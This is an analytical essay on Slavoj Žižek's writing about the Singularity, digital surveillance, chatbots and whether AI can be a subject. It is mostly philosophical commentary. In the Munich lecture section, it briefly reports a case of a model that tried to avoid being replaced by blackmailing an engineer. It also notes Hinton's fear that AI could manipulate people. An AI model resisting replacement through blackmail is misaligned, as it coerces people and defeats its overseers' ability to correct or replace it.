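In an essay in The Philosophical Salon, Žižek proposes the "risky hypothesis" that a network of linked minds would be "extremely solipsistic", though one might expect it to feel crowded. He wrote the essay in 2018 or later, since its notes cite a work from that year.

Žižek's model is Samuel Beckett's novel *The Unnamable*, whose narrator has no certain name, body or surroundings. The narrator hears voices, suspects that even the word "I" comes from them, and cannot stop talking. Žižek reads the novel with the help of a seminar that Jacques-Alain Miller gave in 2006–07 on Lacan's last years. Miller described a kind of speech addressed to nobody, with no meaning for an analyst to decode. In ordinary conversation people have to guess what others mean, which keeps them aware of the other person. Žižek thinks that minds without this distance between them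 would have nobody to talk to, only a stream of thoughts belonging to no one in particular.

Beckett's narrator also splits into two figures. Mahood exists only as long as others perceive him, and Worm is mindless matter on which others try to impose language. Žižek suggests that a person in the Singularity would similarly be both a flow of shared thoughts and a piece of the machinery, and would know it. Because of that knowledge, "the subject as 'empty' $ persists in its minimal distance from Singularity". He says this holds only if some minimal form of subjectivity survives. In *The digital police state* he drops this condition, writing that a person's feelings, memories and hopes might be lost in the collective space, but "the subject will survive as a pure $".

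In the Munich lecture he says the reverse. He expects that someone fully immersed in Neuralink would keep a jumble of memories, longings and fantasies, but that the subject would be gone: "Only here does the subject disappear." He rejects the view that "the pure form of a subject may survive", attributing it to "some theorists of AI" without mentioning that he had held it himself.

In both positions, Žižek denies that rich inner experience is what sets people apart from machines, and looks instead to the gap that he calls the subject. In 2019 he thought this gap would remain even after the experience was lost, but in 2026 he has the gap disappearing while the experience continues. The word "fully" might have reconciled the two positions if the earlier essays had dealt only with partial immersion, but they already described people whose whole inner life had been absorbed. He had also considered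 the later view in 2019, when he asked whether people might lose the unconscious by entering the Singularity. He answered that they would not, because the lost world of language would "continue to echo".

That answer suggests a better way to reconcile them. People who grew up speaking and were connected as adults might feel the loss of language as an absence, and so remain subjects in Žižek's sense. People connected from birth would have nothing to miss. Žižek does not draw this distinction, though, and the simplest explanation is that he changed his mind. In Munich he says the unconscious depends on an original repression, which he thinks a closed digital system has no room for. His hopes also changed. In 2019 he saw the surviving subject as a source of suffering but also of "a new hope", whereas in 2026 he speaks of having to "resuscitate" it.

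### Police, commons and digital feudalism

Žižek doubts that people in the Singularity could connect and disconnect as they liked. He imagines a sadist who feels the pain of the person he is torturing, and asks whether this would add to the sadist's pleasure or cause a breakdown. Since some experiences would clash this badly, something would have to limit what people shared. Whoever set the limits would have great power, and being able to stay outside the network would become a privilege.

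*The digital police state* describes an early precedent for digital control. In the 1790s the German philosopher J. G. Fichte described a state in which the police know roughly where every citizen is at every hour and stop crimes before they happen. He wanted everyone to carry an identity card with a picture. Hegel objected that the state should leave citizens alone in matters not essential to it. He also mocked the plan as unworkable, since supervising each citizen would take at least half a dozen others. Žižek points out that computers have removed this practical difficulty. He also thinks digital control is more dangerous than Fichte's police, because people experience it as freedom. Someone browsing the web gets what they want and, without noticing, hands over a record of their habits that companies can sell.

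Žižek takes seriously the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that a machine might come to know people better than they know themselves. It could remember every doubt someone had about their marriage, or vote more consistently than a person who had just been charmed by a demagogue. Harari also warns of a split between an upgraded elite and everyone else. Žižek calls this the most realistic outcome, but wonders whether the elite would control the machines that upgraded them.

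Szymaniec calls Žižek's account of freedom "a fairly typical technological dystopia" that adds little to the debate, beyond a useful reminder that people can formally consent and still be unfree. That seems fair, since many of its ideas come from Harari and Shoshana Zuboff, who coined "surveillance capitalism". Žižek's own contribution is mostly the comparison with Fichte.

His main proposal in 2019 was to treat the web as a commons, something that belongs to everyone. He said the enemy was the combination of corporations such as Google and Facebook with state security agencies. He did not want citizens to police the network themselves, because he thinks a "people's militia" always ends up serving one part of society against another. Szymaniec notes that Žižek never says how to regulate technologies that enhance people. In Munich, after mentioning Musk's plan to put data centres in space,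 beyond "any social control", Žižek called for "a radical social transformation" without describing its institutions.

Žižek found an ally in Pope Leo XIV, whose first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, appeared on 25 May 2026 and deals with AI, concentrated private power and the wish to re-engineer human nature. The encyclical contrasts the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah's patient rebuilding of Jerusalem, according to Colsy's *Is Magnifica Humanitas aimed at Peter Thiel's techno-political empire?* (2026). Two weeks later, Žižek took the encyclical as the starting point for his column "Who is the Antichrist today?" in the Argentine newspaper Perfil (2026). He warned of "digital feudalism", in which a few technology monopolies hold the wealth and the power over algorithms because nothing restrains AI except profit.

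The title is aimed at the billionaire investor Peter Thiel, who had asked in an October 2025 essay whether modern science would "summon or suppress the Antichrist" (IBTimes UK, *Peter Thiel Warns AI Could 'Summon the Antichrist'*). In July 2026, after Žižek's column, Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe described the Antichrist as a kindly technocrat who talks about safety and global coordination. Fortune (2026) remarked that this exactly described the people who want to regulate Thiel. Žižek cannot entirely dismiss the worry, because his own essay on Fichte is about a state that controls too much in the name of preventing harm. Unlike Thiel, he sees the corporations as part of that control.

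Regulating AI across borders would also require rival governments to cooperate. Žižek's August 2026 essay *Płoną pożary, których nie da się ugasić* ("Fires are burning that cannot be put out") begins with wildfires so hot that they create their own storms. He argues that no great crisis can be contained in a world of rivalry and suspicion, because such a world is stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game theory problem, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For instance, two governments might both be safer without a dangerous technology, but each builds it for fear that the other will.

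The puzzle is less hopeless when the same players meet repeatedly and can check on each other. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Governments would find it much harder to count copies of a computer program.

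## Essays on chatbots, from “Artificial Idiocy” to the 2026 Munich lecture

Žižek turned to chatbots in "Artificial Idiocy", a column that Project Syndicate distributed in March 2023 and the Taipei Times reprinted. ChatGPT had been out for about four months, and people were worried that it would end the student essay. Žižek thought it more pressing to ask how a chatbot should respond to racist or sexist abuse from a user and which political opinions it should refuse to voice, but he spent most of the column on irony.

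Žižek's first example is a bar that offers one beer for the price of two, with a second beer free. Anyone who knows the usual "buy one, get one free" offer sees that this one cancels itself out, and may like the bar for its honesty. He asks whether a chatbot would notice the trick.

In another example, a friend went to a psychoanalyst after a traumatic experience. He assumed that analysts want to hear about hatred of one's father, so he spent the first session inventing some. The analyst reproached him for speaking that way about the man who had made him what he was. The analyst was pretending never to have heard of Freud, and so let him know that the performance had failed. Žižek doubts that a chatbot would understand this.

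Žižek faults chatbots for being "not stupid enough", because they cannot play dumb on purpose. This fits his earlier praise for Laibach, the band that repeated official slogans with a straight face, since Laibach chose to take the words literally.

He also compares chatbots with Prince Myshkin, the hero of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, who he thinks answers every challenge with sincere platitudes, as a chatbot does. Žižek prefers the theologian Rowan Williams's reading, in which Myshkin sets off the disasters around him because he does not notice his effect on people. Readers more often see him as a saintly man whom a brutal world drives mad. A well-meaning machine might do harm in the same way as Williams's Myshkin, but Žižek gives no example.

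### Two claims about irony

Žižek claims that chatbots miss irony. He says the real danger is that people who talk to chatbots will start to talk like them, saying only what they think they want to say. He does not report trying the beer example on a chatbot, and he tested neither claim.

The first claim now looks wrong. In *Do Transformers Dream of Real Sheep?* (2025), Yuxuan Zhang describes trying a similar joke, about coffee without milk, in 2024 on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. Žižek had used that joke in *Hegel in a Wired Brain* to show what a machine would miss. GPT-4o explained at once that the coffee is the same either way and that the waiter's offer makes no practical difference.

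GPT-4o did worse when Zhang asked for similar jokes. In one early attempt, a waiter who had run out of ham offered a turkey sandwich without ham. Zhang pointed out that only the description should change. GPT-4o then produced a customer who orders a BLT without lettuce and is told that the kitchen is out of lettuce but could make one without tomato. Zhang rates these later jokes as highly as the original, but they copy its form and miss what makes it work. Plain coffee never had milk in it, whereas a BLT normally contains tomato, so the customer would get a different sandwich.

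The coffee joke is also old, so the model may have been trained on explanations of it. And Zhang asked directly for the punchline. Answering that is easier than noticing a hint in conversation, as the analyst's patient had to. Google's Gemini and Baidu's Ernie Bot failed even with help. Still, GPT-4o explained the joke correctly, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

Žižek has a subtler version of the claim, about how thoughts form. The German writer Heinrich von Kleist argued in 1805 that people often work out an idea while speaking. Žižek's example is a speech in which Stalin promised to fight even those who opposed collective farming only in their thoughts. Žižek supposes that Stalin got carried away, heard what he had said and decided to stand by it. By contrast, he thinks a chatbot has only a kind of auto-complete. But a language model also produces its answer one piece at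 a time, each depending on those before it, so it too starts a sentence before the end exists. Žižek would have to show that nothing in the model corresponds to Stalin's noticing what he had said.

The second claim is harder to assess because it predicts a change in people. Testing it would require following heavy users and similar non-users over time and comparing how they speak. Counting how often they use words typical of chatbots would be fairly easy, but someone can pick up those words and still use them sarcastically. The prediction also depends partly on the first claim. If chatbots can handle irony, people are less likely to lose it by talking to them, though users may copy a chatbot's usual bland manner rather than the irony it can produce on request.

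In his Munich lecture, Žižek quotes a remark that people who receive a message written with AI are answering "an AI-polished version of their friend". Writing this way could spread a chatbot's style through people's letters without changing how anyone talks. His prediction is plausible, but he has offered no evidence for it.

### The *Sublation* debate

Also in March 2023, the Lacanian writer Duane Rousselle argued in Sublation Magazine's *Escaping the Meta-Verse* that "we dream outside of ourselves today". Freud had described how dreams disguise thoughts, for instance by merging several into one image or shifting emphasis from one thing to another. Rousselle thought ChatGPT did the same with text, but without a dreamer.

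He discussed *Nothing, Forever*, an endless AI-written parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld* that streamed on Twitch. The stream went offline for 14 days after its main character made a transphobic joke, then returned with a small change. Rousselle saw the blunder as a brief awakening, in which viewers recognised something monstrous of their own in the program. He distinguished this censorship from prohibition, which denies people a satisfaction. The censor alters the dream just enough for them to go on dreaming.

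The theologian Mark Murphy built on this in *ChatGPT: A New Unconscious?*, where he called ChatGPT "an unconscious without responsibility". A user can get it to write something obscene, enjoy the result and blame the machine. Murphy imagined people sending AI personas to fight about politics on Twitter and disowning them when they went too far. Freud, by contrast, thought people were responsible for what they said even when they had not meant to say it.

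Žižek responded in "ChatGPT Says What Our Unconscious Radically Represses". He took over Murphy's account of people blaming their AI. When Belshaw praised Žižek for this point in *Žižek on ChatGPT*, he quoted a passage that was Murphy's almost word for word. Žižek added his own objection, asking why jouissance does not overwhelm users, as it does psychotics, if a machine has really brought the unconscious into the open. He thought chatbots hide the unconscious "more than anything else". He called them "machines of perversion", and more repressive than strict censorship, because they let people spit out all their dirty fantasies.

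This follows from how Lacanians think about repression, though it sounds like a contradiction. Someone forbidden to say something finds an indirect way to express it, perhaps through a joke or a slip, and an analyst can learn from that. If a chatbot will write out any fantasy on request, its user has no need to be indirect and may take the fantasy for the whole truth. But the argument works only if chatbots write whatever people ask for, and commercial ones refuse many requests. Rousselle had at least made their censorship part of his theory.

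Sublation Magazine's *Less Human Than Human* accused Žižek of overrating the technology. It replaced chatbots with search engines in two of Žižek's sentences and argued that the altered sentences were no less accurate. It also argued that machine learning only finds statistical relationships among words, so it lacks language in the sense Lacan's theory needs. It said the left should worry about office jobs instead.

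The substitution is a fair way to check whether Žižek had said anything specific to chatbots, and part of his point is specific to them. A search engine can find an obscene story, but it cannot write one on request about the user's boss. The author also expected progress to slow within a few years as companies ran out of good training text, but it did not. Žižek was writing about what people do with chatbots, which depends only partly on what chatbots understand. The author concedes that a machine of perversion might not need much language.

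Rousselle later said in *ChatGPT, From a Window in Baltimore* that his essay had probably just added to the "enduring interpretive frenzy" he had anticipated in it.

### The Munich lecture

Žižek gave a much fuller account in the Munich lecture of May 2026, which he admitted reused a lot of older material. He began by applying his old argument about alienation to AI. He argued that people find their place in the system's own gaps and contradictions, rather than by taking control of AI as their own product, which is the obvious remedy for its power over them. He did not say what people should do once they find that place.

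He then asks who is speaking when a chatbot answers. He quotes Paul Hoard, who argues that users address an imagined master and get a reply with nobody behind it. Hoard calls this the *university discourse*, Lacan's name for speech that relies on established knowledge, as a textbook does. Žižek agrees with much of this, but for him a discourse is a bond between people, and a chatbot takes no part in one. He describes the chatbot as "knowledge without a knower". The real master is the company or person who controls the algorithm. Someone who asks a chatbot which loan to choose gets advice that sounds neutral, although a company has shaped how the chatbot answers.

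Žižek quotes Alenka Zupančič, who argues in an essay for his newsletter that people become subjects by wondering what others want from them. Lacan put this as the question "Che vuoi?", Italian for "What do you want?" A child whose mother says "You're just like your father" may spend years working out what she meant. Zupančič doubts that ChatGPT ever wonders what its users want beyond what they say, whereas users wonder a great deal about ChatGPT.

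Žižek's example is *Pluribus*, a television series in which a virus from space joins nearly everyone on Earth into one contented mind. The joined people still serve whoever sent the virus, without knowing what the sender wants from them. He therefore thinks they remain human in a way that an AI agent is not.

Žižek quotes a passage about recent AI behaviour that is awkward for this argument, but he doesn't discuss the problem. In it, a model tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer over an affair. A blackmailer needs some idea of what the victim wants and fears. Žižek could reply that finding someone's weak point is different from being troubled about what one means to them. The difference is real, but it would be very hard to detect from a chatbot's answers.

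Users know that a chatbot is no master but treat it as one anyway, which Žižek calls disavowal. The term fits the familiar case of someone who can explain that a chatbot only predicts words but still feels hurt when it criticises their poem. It fits Žižek's own example less well. He imagines someone who mistakes an AI religious adviser for a human being and comes to believe in God, and he asks whether this faith would differ from one that a priest had inspired. Disavowal requires knowing the truth, and this person doesn't know that the adviser is an AI.

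Finally, Žižek says people experience AI as a "maternal superego" that orders them to enjoy. He compares it to Donald Trump's boast that Americans are begging him to let them stop winning, and that he will make them win even more. He thinks people obey AI in the same way, because they never get enough and keep asking questions. A simpler explanation is that companies design their products to keep people using them longer because the companies gain from it. Both could be true, but Žižek does not explain why plenty of people can ask a chatbot one simple question and then close it.

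### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, has warned that AI may wipe out humanity. In August 2025 he doubted that companies could keep AI submissive, since future systems might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He suggested building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would care about people even after it became smarter than them, but admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

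Žižek replies that *The Matrix* already shows this arrangement. The film's machines keep people in a gigantic womb, where they are safe and as happy as possible. The comparison is a little hasty, because most mothers want their children to grow up and leave. But it does show that an AI could care about people's safety and contentment without respecting their choices, and Hinton would need to say how it should weigh those choices against safety and contentment.

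In the Munich lecture, Žižek also gives two answers to whether AI needs people. He discusses the "dead internet", a vision of data circulating among machines with no humans involved, which he had written about a year earlier in *Why We Remain Alive Also in a Dead Internet* (2025). He first calls this vision an ideological fantasy and says that if people disappeared, the machines "would also fall apart". At the end, he says that AI could in principle reproduce itself forever without people, and that the fantasy is instead the belief that it needs them, which he calls a "desperate attempt to assert our central role".

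He may mean the first statement to describe how things look from inside the fantasy, and the second to describe what people accept once they give the fantasy up, but he does not say so. He reaches both conclusions through psychoanalysis, although a machine's survival depends more obviously on power stations, mines and chip factories, where people still work.

### Can a chatbot be a subject?

Žižek says that the failure to express oneself fully in words "is the subject". If so, it is not obvious why he excludes chatbots, which also work in words and often fail.

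*AI Signifies, Therefore It Is Subject*, a reply that appeared online on 30 May 2026, objects that if a subject needs no soul or lived experience, nobody can rule out a machine for lacking them. It argues that the test is instead whether AI's outputs open a gap between what people demand and what they get, or between a rule and its exceptions, and that they plainly do. A commenter on the lecture gave the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2025 got stuck in loops of self-reproach when it could not complete a task, behaviour that Google treated as a bug.

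Zhang concludes that language models can partly enter the unconscious but do not yet have one equivalent to a human's. In Zhang's view, a model that picks likely next words seems unable to make an unplanned slip, and it cannot start a conversation by itself. But it learned its abilities from texts rather than from a programmer's rules, and it can combine false statements into a coherent account, much as people do when they make sense of their world. Zhang considers the inability to speak first the most serious objection, though this seems to depend on how developers set up the product, since a company could have its chatbot message users every morning.

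Zupančič suggests that human language has gaps no speaker can fill, and that people may have uploaded those gaps to AI along with the texts. In that case they have uploaded "half of the subject", and chatbots' confident false statements might be a sign of it. The missing half is a relation to the gap. A person can run up against something they cannot say and begin to question it, while a chatbot just produces more text. Zupančič worries less that AI will become a subject than that it won't, and will surround people with speech that belongs to nobody.

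Žižek's text allows a similar answer. On his view, failure produces a subject only where language has a place for what is missing from it. His example is Marx's "Asiatic mode of production", a label for every economy that did not fit Marx's other categories. The label looks like another category but marks a gap in the classification. (He also cites phlogiston, but mistakenly says it was used to explain the movement of light. Chemists used it to explain burning.) A person's name works a little like Marx's label, because it stands for someone without saying what they are.

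Žižek thinks AI has no such place. Its words form a closed system in which each differs from the rest, and anything outside is merely not yet known. What he calls "primordial repression" did not shut anything out at the start, so there is no subject. When a chatbot fails, the gap exists for the reader, and the chatbot has no relation to it.

This is a reasonable reply to *AI Signifies*, whose test is so easy that a broken ticket machine would pass it, since it also opens a gap between what people demand and what they get. But Žižek asserts that AI is closed without showing it. He says only that it "can obviously function in this way", which does not mean that it does. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of terms like Marx's, and he would have to explain why the models don't also pick up the holes those terms mark, as Zupančič thinks they might.

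He would also need a way to distinguish a system that relates to its own failure from one that only writes as if it did. Psychoanalysts rely almost entirely on what their patients say and do, so he must give a reason for dismissing everything a chatbot says as imitation. His conclusion follows from his description of language models, but he hardly examines how they work.

### The reply to Harari

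Three months later he sounded less certain. *Harari's 2030s* (Žižek, 2026) responds to a short talk in which Yuval Noah Harari predicted that the world would be unrecognisable by 2030. Žižek agrees that humanity as people have known it is ending, but he thinks 2030 will surprise Harari's followers too. He dates the beginning of this humanity to the first use of language, which he places around 10,000 years ago, but people had already been speaking for tens of thousands of years by then.

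Harari thinks language is becoming independent of people and starting to act by itself. Žižek asks whether a language without subjects would still work as a language. He also doubts that language consists only of calculation and the expression of emotion, as Harari's account seems to require.

Harari now says that AI already knows people better than they know themselves, and that it can make decisions nobody programmed and even redefine its own tasks. Žižek replies that of course people do not know themselves well, because they have an unconscious. On decisions, he thinks human freedom ultimately depends on what Freud called the death drive, which he describes as "the choice of nothing". A hunger striker who refuses every offer, even good ones, comes close to what he means.

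He then asks to what extent AI has subjectivity, a death drive or an unconscious, and says that the question "remains open", although the title of his Munich lecture had already answered it. He may be leaving room for future systems, since he also said in Munich that the ultimate implications of AI were not yet clear. But "to what extent" suggests that a machine could be a subject to some degree, and his Munich argument does not easily allow for degrees of subjectivity.
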